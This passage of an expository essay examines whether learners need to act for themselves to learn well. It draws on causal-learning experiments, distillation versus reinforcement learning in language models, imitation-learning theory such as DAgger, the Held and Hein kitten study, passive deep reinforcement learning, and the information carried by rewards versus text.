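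What happens when the learner can't experiment, and has to work from a mixture of evidence? Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language-model-style networks on invented systems. In the test systems, X raises Y, but a hidden cause makes the two negatively correlated. The network saw a few records from a system and had to predict Y for various settings of X. When all the records came from interventions on X, it got the direction of the effect right in 41 of 50 systems and backwards in 4. A network with only observational records managed 7 right and 29 backwards. With both kinds of record, the score was 18 right and 19 backwards. (In the remaining systems, the predictions hardly changed with X.)

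The third network had learned how to use interventions. When Xun deleted the observational records from its input, the network got 7 of 9 systems right without further training. This looks like Reading 3, in which a model has knowledge but doesn't use it. If language models behave similarly, a page of misleading correlations could outweigh a correct experimental result next to it in the prompt.

That condition is far from certain. Xun's systems are synthetic, the records are bare numbers without explanations, and the result changed with network size. A network with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed more effects when given mixed records, but with intervention records alone it got only 14 of 50 systems right. Every effect in the training systems was positive, and on a separate set of problems with negative effects, the networks still nearly always predicted positive ones. A passive learner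 can evidently pick up both a sound method and a bias from the same records.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier tests of causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when the right objects ("blickets") are placed on it. In a 2022 experiment, agents trained passively, by imitation, learned the causal structures in their training data but failed on new ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning failed in the same way, so the result doesn't show that acting works better. The problem may have been too little variety in training, as it was for the agents with 195 graphs.

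Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let people and six language models experiment with four objects and a machine of this type. The machine switched on either with any of the causal objects (the "any" rule) or only with all of them together (the "all" rule). GPT-5 identified the causal objects and the rule in all 24 "any" games and 22 of 24 "all" games. The weakest model, deepseek-chat, did so in 11 "any" games and 1 "all" game. Among adults who experimented freely, 48 of 51 succeeded with the "any" rule and 34 of 51 with the "all" rule.

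Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the best humans on the "all" rule, but they define the best humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. By the counts above, GPT-5 did better than the average adult, while the other five models did worse on the harder rule. These results don't isolate what models learn from text, because developers had also used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models among the six, including GPT-5.

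### Written solutions from a larger model

Developers now often train a small model on text generated by a larger one, a method called distillation. When the larger model learned by trial and error and the smaller one is trained only on the resulting text, distillation tests how well a model can learn from another model's actions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and the response followed the required format. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built DeepSeek-R1 using both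 reinforcement learning and training on selected examples.

DeepSeek next trained two copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first learned from 800,000 samples generated by DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The second received more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Test | Trained on R1's solutions | Trained by its own reinforcement learning |
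|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The copy trained only on text did better on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

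Reinforcement learning also worked without a teacher, but less well. To check this, DeepSeek trained an older 7-billion-parameter model. It was released before the first "reasoning" models, so it was unlikely to have been trained on their output. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its standard version.

Later work found that the student needs few examples. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each. They then trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on all the solutions, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 61.2%. Other teams had used reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems to train three models from the same base, and these scored between 27.3% and 50.6%. On AIME 2025, the distilled model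 scored 50.0% and the best of the three scored 33.3%.

Comparing methods by the number of training problems favors distillation somewhat, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because each distillation example came with a long solution from a much stronger model. But those solutions also gave the student useful examples of how to reconsider its work. DeepSeek-R1 often uses words like "wait" and "alternatively" when it questions a step or tries another approach. The student learned to do the same, while the model trained directly with reinforcement learning that Hu and colleagues examined most closely rarely did. When they blocked the student from producing such words, its score dropped but stayed comparable, and it often changed course in other ways, so it seems to have learned more than a style. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise concludes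 that distillation can add reasoning patterns from the teacher that the base model lacked.

Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning varies a lot. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares results from DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek's result was an average of 71.55 with distillation and 58.45 with reinforcement learning, while Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning scored higher. On three easier mathematics tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6%, and DeepSeek's distilled model averaged 91.4%.

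Differences this small may reflect the tests more than the training. DAPO, the winning model in that comparison, is also one of the three that Hu and colleagues tested, and it scored 91.6% on MATH-500 in one paper and 68.0% in the other. Hu and colleagues suspect that DAPO scored low because its training had accepted only whole-number answers. The advantage of distillation from a strong teacher looks more reliable on harder problems.

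### Whether the learner has to be the one who acts

DeepSeek's comparison is good evidence that a learner can acquire a skill from another system's trial and error, but not that the skill could have arisen without any. *DeepSeek-R1* states that without reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning would have remained "largely unexplored", and that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation moved the trial and error from the student to the teacher. This can save a great deal of money, since one teacher's solutions can train any number of students, but it doesn't remove the cost of training the teacher.

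Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because a proof that works for the teacher works for the student. A recipe may not carry over in the same way, since food that cooks well on one stove may burn on another. A student of mathematics also doesn't need to find out anything about its surroundings during the test. The agents with the five-variable graphs did need to, and they failed when they couldn't experiment.

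Learners may get more out of the same evidence if they gathered it themselves. Samiei and colleagues paired each of their adult experimenters with another adult who watched the tests and saw the same results. With the "all" rule, 69% of the experimenters identified the right objects. Fewer watchers did, but 45% still succeeded. Confounding can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same interventions. Samiei and colleagues think the experimenters did better because they could choose tests that checked the hypotheses they had in mind at the time.

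A third group chose their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% identified the right objects, so the benefit doesn't come from planning experiments alone. It's hard to conclude much more from this group, because the mismatched results could easily have misled them.

Language models can also learn by a method in between, called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own solution, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher model's. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method with reinforcement learning, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

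The method may make a student's attempts less varied. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a student smaller than the Qwen team's improved from 4.2% to 12.0% on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. The Qwen team's student became slightly more likely to solve an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 64 attempts. These results don't contradict each other, because the smaller student started from a base model and learned from a much weaker teacher. The Qwen team's figures suggest that a student already trained on a teacher's solutions can still gain from its own attempts, and can gain more when the teacher corrects every token than when the only feedback is whether the answer was right.

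## Mistakes that only a learner's own actions reveal

The Qwen team's student probably gained from its own attempts partly because a good teacher's solutions seldom show the mistakes a weaker student will make. Suppose our cook learns hollandaise by watching a chef make it a hundred times. The chef lowers the heat at the first sign of trouble, so his sauce never comes close to curdling. When she makes it herself, one small misjudgement brings her sauce close to curdling within minutes, and none of the demonstrations showed her what to do next.

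The demonstrations cover only the situations the chef gets into, but the learner has to act in the ones she gets into. Her problem differs from the self-delusion in the game with the prize and the frog. In that game, the expert knew something the record left out, whereas she and the chef can see the same things in the pan.

### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. An expert with policy π* performs a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. An imitator π chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, so that lower is better, then

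J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The imitator has T chances to make its first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, where it can lose up to T steps. The expected loss is therefore at most T²ε steps, and in some problems it does grow this fast.

For example, take an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps. If the imitator never recovers from its first error, it is still on track after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ. The average number of steps it loses is

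Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, for t from 1 to 100

If it corrects each error at once, it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test on the expert's states couldn't distinguish the two imitators. The bound allows a loss of 100 steps, the whole task, so it is not much use at this length. The quadratic growth is easier to see in short tasks. Without recovery, the imitator loses about 0.53 steps of a 10-step task and 1.97 steps of a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

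Sequence prediction can go wrong in the same way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each output from the correct previous one, much as a language model does in pretraining. In use, the program must predict each output from its own previous one. The formula they give implies that an error rate of 1% in training leads to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 outputs.

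### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), that collects the missing examples. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task while a program records each state and the expert's action.
2. A learning algorithm trains a first policy to imitate those actions.
3. The policy performs the task, and the program records the states it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
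4. For each of these states, the expert says what he or she would have done there. The answers are only labels for training, as the policy has already acted.
5. The program adds the newly labelled states to all the earlier data, and the learning algorithm trains the next policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The developers keep whichever policy does best in a validation test.

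The expert can also sometimes take over in step 3, less often with each round. This can help because the earliest policies spend a lot of time in states that a better policy would never reach. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models, with a larger model as the expert.

DAgger comes with a better guarantee. After enough rounds, one of its policies π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

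Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states that the successive learners visited, and O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the middle term is 1 step if the expert can recover immediately and 5 steps if recovery takes five steps.

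The bound therefore grows linearly with T only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. A cook can rescue a curdled sauce with a fresh yolk, for example, but cannot rescue a burnt one. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The two error rates also cover different states, with ε measured on the expert's and ε_N on the learner's own. If the learner's states are harder to judge, ε_N will be larger than ε.

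Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space. Plain imitation didn't improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15.

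The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed how to get over an obstacle from right next to it. DAgger learned this because its early policies also got stuck, and the expert then labelled those states. Its final policies travelled an average of about 3,000 units on stages around 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

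On a handwriting task, the benefit was much smaller. The program read a word letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. It identified 83.6% of letters correctly when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous guess was only a small part of the input, which also included an image of the letter, so a wrong guess had little effect on the next one.

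### When demonstrations are enough

For years, researchers took the gap between T² and T to show that interaction with an expert has a basic advantage over demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of the gap came from how people had analysed behavioural cloning. They prove that if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

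J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for reward instead of cost, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose there are a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, and a single reward of 1 for success at the end. With 95% confidence, the imitator's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the number of steps and the possible loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger.

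The proof uses the probability that the imitator disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run, rather than at a single step. An imitator that makes independent errors on 1% of steps will disagree somewhere in 63% of 100-step runs, which is why it can lose 37 steps. Foster and colleagues show that with enough demonstrations, the right kind of training doesn't produce such an imitator. If the imitator disagrees with the expert in only 1% of runs, it loses at most one step in 100 on average, even if it never recovers from an error.

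The result requires that training minimise the log loss, as pretraining does, and that the policies available to the learner include the expert's. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that what it learns at step 3 also helps at step 30. Removing the dependence on task length completely also requires a limit on the total reward that is the same for tasks of any length.

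Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better on every problem. For any number of demonstrations n and any length T, they construct a problem in which even a learner that can question the expert loses at least a constant times T/n, although every mistake is easy to correct. If the expert acts partly at random, both imitation and interactive learning can need a number of demonstrations that grows with T².

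In experiments, longer tasks made little or no difference to imitators that controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game. But an imitator that had to close open brackets in the right order got worse as the sequences grew. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

Interaction can still help with particular problems. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but any first move is easy to correct at the second step. A passive imitator has to learn the whole pattern. With DAgger, the learner can do the first step badly and learn the correction, which takes far fewer examples. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but it resembles the situation of a cook who can't match a chef's seasoning by eye and learns to taste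 and adjust instead.

The requirement that the learner can represent the expert's policy is hard to meet in practice. The kart's controller, for example, was a linear function of the pixels, and the human driver's steering probably was not. The requirement can also fail when developers distil a powerful teacher into a weaker student. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when it fails, next-token prediction can select a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even if that best model is nearly right.

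Letting the learner act doesn't necessarily solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same problem, including those used in interactive imitation. They also show that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for extracting that information needs an impractical amount of computation. This is a limit on efficient algorithms, so it isn't evidence for Reading 1.

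The comparison also depends on how we measure the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count complete runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the states that the expert has to label, and proves that an interactive learner needs less of the expert's time when mistakes are easy to correct. A chef who tells the cook to turn down the heat has made one decision, whereas another demonstration would take a hundred. This supports Reading 4, in which both routes work but one takes less effort. The argument assumes that the chef can judge a single moment in someone else's cooking about as easily as he can make his own sauce.

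### When actions are continuous

A program that chooses among five buttons can match an expert exactly, but one that sets the force of a robot arm will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a single push dies away on its own.

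Their proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but whose corrections would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it has. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle down by themselves, but then the learner wouldn't be imitating the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the two systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a difficult system of this kind, applying no control led to larger errors than the learned policies at first but eventually did better.

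This is another case where two situations look the same in the records but call for different actions. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions the expert didn't take. If it did, it could avoid the problem, though perhaps only with a lot of computation. It can also avoid the problem without acting during training if the demonstrations are varied enough. In the simulation, committing to several actions at a time ("action chunking") helped, as did a more complex kind of random policy.

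*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats the proof as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure isn't enough, and turns to other remedies. But the proof concerns worst cases. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, yet its imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones.

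### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Imitators and DAgger learn from different data, so comparing them can't show whether acting would matter if both had the same data. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment designed to separate the effect of acting from the effect of the data. They used ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. In the light, one kitten of each pair walked around in a harness linked to a small gondola, which carried the other kitten along the same kind of path. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten could change what it saw by taking steps.

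Held and Hein then put each kitten on a raised platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep drop on the other. A sheet of glass made both sides safe. Each active kitten climbed down 12 times and chose the shallow side every time. A kitten choosing at random would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing this. The passive kittens chose the shallow side about half the time. Held and Hein later let passive kittens move around freely in the light for 48 hours, and those they retested behaved normally.

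The passive kittens acquired what they lacked within two days, so it is hard to read the experiment as evidence that missing the chance to act early in life does permanent harm. We can't tell from the result what they had lacked. They may not have perceived the depth, or they may have perceived it without connecting it to where they put their feet. The second possibility is close to Reading 3, in which a learner has knowledge but doesn't use it.

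Attention is another possible explanation. A walking kitten has a reason to watch where it is going, unlike a kitten in a gondola. The apparatus matched what was in front of the kittens' eyes, but it couldn't match how closely they looked. If attention made the difference, watching something interesting might have worked as well as walking.

Later work on kittens gives some context for the quick recovery. MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, kept kittens in total darkness until they were six weeks old. Within about two days of first seeing light, three of these kittens followed a swinging ball with their heads and eyes. On average, they began to strike at a small ball two days after they began to follow it. Fine vision took much longer. Five dark-reared kittens needed an average of five and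 a half days to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and about three months to see as sharply as other kittens their age.

The study involved few animals, and it isn't a replication of Held and Hein's experiment because it had no passive group. It does make a two-day recovery more believable by showing that some visually guided behaviour can appear very quickly. It also shows that different visual skills develop separately, so a kitten that fails on the platform may still see well in other ways. The first strikes seemed to be aimed at a fixed distance, wherever the target was. They changed with more time in the light, but MacNeill and colleagues didn't measure this change in detail, and their results don't establish whether it came from missing the target or simply from seeing more.

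### Two networks and one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the kitten experiment for neural networks. An active agent plays a video game, and a passive agent learns from the active agent's play. The researchers call this "tandem" learning. Both networks process every training example, so attention in the kittens' sense can't explain a difference between them.

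Both agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking a in s. When an agent plays, it usually takes the action with the highest value. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the agent's own estimates. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another "bootstrapping".

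The two networks have the same design but start from different random parameters. The active agent plays for 200 rounds of a million steps each, occasionally choosing an action at random. Both networks train on the same examples in the same order. The passive agent plays only in tests and does not learn from them.

Ostrovski and colleagues ran this experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been enough for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions as best in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

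A passive learner can fail in this way even though it sees the result of every recorded action. For example, an apprentice watching a chef who never uses full heat may come to believe that full heat makes the best hollandaise, because nothing she sees contradicts this. When she cooks for herself, she therefore turns the heat up full, and one ruined sauce would correct her. An active learner tends to try the actions it overrates and find out that they are bad, while a passive learner keeps its mistaken belief.

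#### What caused the failure

Bootstrapping was an obvious possible cause, since it can spread one overestimate to many other states. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network towards targets calculated from the active network's values. The overestimates disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it.

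The range of actions in the data mattered more. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent did better relative to it. Randomness in the game itself had no substantial effect, presumably because it didn't add new actions to the data. Letting the passive agent learn from a longer stretch of past play helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline. Extra training on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.

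The remaining factor was how the networks generalise. A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each action in each state, so training on common actions also changes its estimates for rare ones. On small control tasks, the gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. In another test, the two agents shared some of their layers, which only the active agent trained. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent played, and it matched the active agent when they shared all but the last layer. Ostrovski and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they didn't measure the faulty generalisation itself.

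The passive agent also did much better when it learned to reproduce the active network's outputs instead of estimating values from rewards. In some games it did as well as the active agent. This is probably because the outputs include a value for every action, whereas the record of play shows only what happened after the action the active agent took. Like the distilled models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the passive agent benefited from conclusions that another system had reached by acting.

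#### Starting from the same skill

In a variant of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for a while and then split it into two identical copies. They stopped training the active copy but let it keep playing, and trained the passive copy on this play. Although the passive copy started with the same policy that generated its data, its performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

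The collapse also happened when the passive copy trained only to predict the total reward that followed each action, without bootstrapping. It predicted rewards well for the actions the active agent usually took, but its predictions for unusual actions were poor and sometimes much too high, which was enough to ruin its play. Testing its accuracy on the recorded data would not have revealed this, just as testing an imitator on the expert's states can't show whether it will recover from its own mistakes.

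In another version, both agents played, and the second learned from a mixture of its own data and the first agent's. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data was the second agent's own, and disappeared when half was.

Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that generating some of one's own experience is "for the most part *necessary*" for learning to act in this way. They offer this as a working conjecture that excludes methods with strong built-in safeguards. I'd also be cautious about extending the result to language models, because the experiments tested agents that estimate the value of actions and then choose the highest. Choosing this way favors actions whose value the agent has overestimated. An agent that imitates recorded actions doesn't compare them with untried ones, and the imitators that Lampinen and colleagues trained succeeded on new problems, provided they could experiment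 at test time.

The comparison with the kittens is also imperfect. The passive network receives a record of which action led to which result, whereas the kitten in the gondola saw the world move independently of its own steps. The network's failure therefore comes from actions that are rare or absent in the record, not from a general lack of information linking actions to their effects.

### Learning from a fixed record without imitating it

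Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. Unlike an imitator, the policy can in principle do better than the people or programs that produced the record, because it can combine the best parts of different attempts. This would be useful to hospitals and robotics companies, because they have large records and their experiments are expensive or dangerous.

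The tandem results depend partly on the passive agent's limited data, since it learned from a store of only the most recent million steps. In 2020, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi reported strong results on Atari games from a fixed record of an agent's entire training, about 200 million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues think the size of the record explains most of the difference. A complete training history includes the agent's early mistakes, so it shows the results of many actions that a skilled player would avoid.

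Researchers can restrict how the learner handles gaps in the record. Some methods keep the new policy close to the recorded actions. Others lower the estimated value of any action the data don't cover well, which counteracts the overestimates seen in the tandem experiments. Still others train a model of the environment to generate the missing experience, though the model can also be wrong about actions that nobody tried.

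All this makes passive learning safer, but it can keep the learner from discovering better actions. A pessimistic cook who never turns the heat up full saves her sauce, but she won't find out if a dish is better that way. The safeguards also don't remove every theoretical limit. The exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions applies to offline reinforcement learning from expert data as well as to imitation, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and deterministic.

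Developers can combine a fixed record with feedback on the learner's own actions. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* also studies learners that start from demonstrations and then get expert labels for states they reach themselves. In simulated control tasks, both the interactive and the combined methods consistently did better than demonstrations alone, provided that labelling a learner's state took only modestly more effort than labelling one in a demonstration.

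## Choosing what to learn from, and how much each signal teaches

An expert has limited time to label a learner's mistakes, so the learner's choice of questions matters. A learner that chooses its questions well can sometimes need only a hundredth of the data. The gain is easiest to see in a problem with one unknown number.

### Ten sauces or a thousand

Suppose the cook wants to find the setting on her dial above which hollandaise curdles. She knows that every sauce cooked above that setting curdles and none cooked below it does. The dial runs from 0 to 1, and she wants an answer accurate to within ε = 0.001.

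One way is to read a record of n sauces that other people cooked on this stove at random settings. On average, the hottest sauce that stayed smooth and the coolest that curdled will each be about 1/n from the true setting, so she needs about 1/ε = 1,000 sauces.

If she picks the settings herself, she can start at 0.5. If that sauce curdles, she tries 0.25 next, and if it doesn't, she tries 0.75. Each sauce halves the stretch of dial that could contain the answer. After n sauces the stretch has length 2⁻ⁿ, so she needs

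n = log₂(1/ε) ≈ 10

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the same two rates from a 2010 survey by Settles. It also gives a Bayesian version in which the number of labels falls from about d/ε to about d log(1/ε), where d measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is.

This is Reading 4, in which both ways of learning can teach the same thing but need different amounts of data. The setting could also be learned from the thousand random sauces. A friend could learn it from the cook's notes on the same ten sauces, so someone has to choose the data well, but it doesn't have to be the learner. A reader can also learn how to experiment, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did.

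### When choosing helps less

How much choosing the settings helps depends on what the cook can learn from a failure. Suppose the sauce works only in a single band covering a thousandth of the dial, and all failures look the same. Each failure then rules out one spot but doesn't show where to try next. Working along the dial in order takes about 500 sauces on average, and picking settings at random takes about 1,000, so choosing only halves the number.

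Either of two kinds of information would restore the large saving. If she can tell a sauce that is too thin from one that has curdled, she knows which way to turn the dial. If a recipe gives her one setting that works, she can find each edge of the band by repeated halving, with about 14 sauces per edge to locate it to a tenth of the band's width. Reading a recipe makes her experiments far more productive here, which will matter for language models.

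Chance also reduces the gain. If one sauce in ten goes wrong through bad luck, the cook can repeat each setting a few times and go with the majority. The gain shrinks further if the risk of curdling rises gradually and she is looking for the point where it passes 50%. Near that point, each sauce is almost a coin toss, and telling a 51% risk from a 50% risk takes about 10,000 sauces. Halving the error then takes four times as many trials. If she knows the shape of the risk curve, the same is true when she picks settings at random, so choosing them reduces the number of trials only by a constant factor. That saving can still be worth having. Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more from adaptive experiments that run more trials on whatever is hardest to estimate.

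Making the random sauces can take less time. A thousand cooks with identical stoves could make all of them in an hour, but the ten chosen sauces have to be made one after another, because each setting depends on the last result. One compromise is to make nine evenly spaced sauces at a time. Each round narrows the answer to a tenth of the remaining range, so three rounds reach the same accuracy with 27 sauces.

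Halving also relies on there being only one curdling point. If a faulty dial had a second hot patch near the bottom, the cook would probably never test there, but sauces made at random settings would reveal it. A learner that uses its own beliefs to choose data can miss whatever those beliefs leave out.

Finally, asking for fewer answers may save nothing. In pretraining, every position in a text already comes with its correct answer. Choosing which texts to train on can still save computation.

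### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Halving works so well because the cook never knows in advance how the next sauce will turn out. If a trial succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1 bit, and ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 stretches of dial. A random sauce teaches her much less. Once she has narrowed the answer to 1% of the dial, 99% of random settings would only confirm what she already knows, and the average result carries less than a hundredth of a bit.

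The same formula limits reinforcement learning when the only reward is a pass or a fail. With DeepSeek's method, for example, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts get the same score.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

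The table is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one therefore takes many attempts.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, uses this formula to explain why developers of reinforcement learning put so much work into the order of their training problems. They want problems the model solves about half the time. He thinks the formula also helps explain the success of self-play, in which a program competes against a copy of itself, because evenly matched players each win about half their games.

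### What a token of text carries

A token of text can carry much more. If a model gave the correct token a probability of p, that token carries −log₂ p bits. Patel compares the two kinds of training on an untrained model that has to pick one of about 100,000 tokens. If the model sees the right token, it gets 16.6 bits. If it only finds out whether its guess was right, it gets about 0.0002 bits, because the guess was almost certain to be wrong.

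His comparison is wrong at high success rates, where he treats the reward as more informative than the correct answer. Anyone who sees the correct answer can also tell whether their guess was right, so on average the answer is at least as informative. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Seeing the correct answer provides 1.36 bits on average, while learning whether the model's best guess was right provides 0.88 bits. The correction makes rewards look slightly worse, so it doesn't weaken his main argument.

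The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the difference for large models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token provides at most about 16 bits of information early in pretraining, and perhaps 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model soon learns to predict much of the text from context. Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has roughly 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, or about 3 bits of storage per token.

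In reinforcement learning on hard problems, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail result. That result provides less than 0.0001 bits of information per token written, about a thirty-thousandth of what a token of text provides. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt may run to a million tokens, which would reduce the information per token by another factor of 100.

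*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches a similar conclusion with shorter attempts. It estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised training. By its count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that is at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

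Ord presents these figures as upper limits, since a model may not learn everything that a signal contains. He adds that partial credit could raise the limit for rewards. He also notes that a fixed ratio would make each step require more compute but wouldn't make progress slow down. Progress would slow if the ratio kept getting worse, as it would if developers trained on longer and longer tasks with one reward at the end. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related post by Ord, describes the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as limited.

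### Bits about what?

Reinforcement learning can be worthwhile even though it provides less information per token than text, because much of the information in text is about what the author wrote next and has no bearing on how to do anything. A recipe for hollandaise might begin with the author's holiday in Provence, and a model that reads it has to predict the name of the village, the weather and the colour of the tablecloth. These details carry many bits because they are surprising, but they don't help with making the sauce. The instruction "Take it off the heat if it starts to look grainy" does help, though it may carry fewer bits than the colour of the tablecloth.

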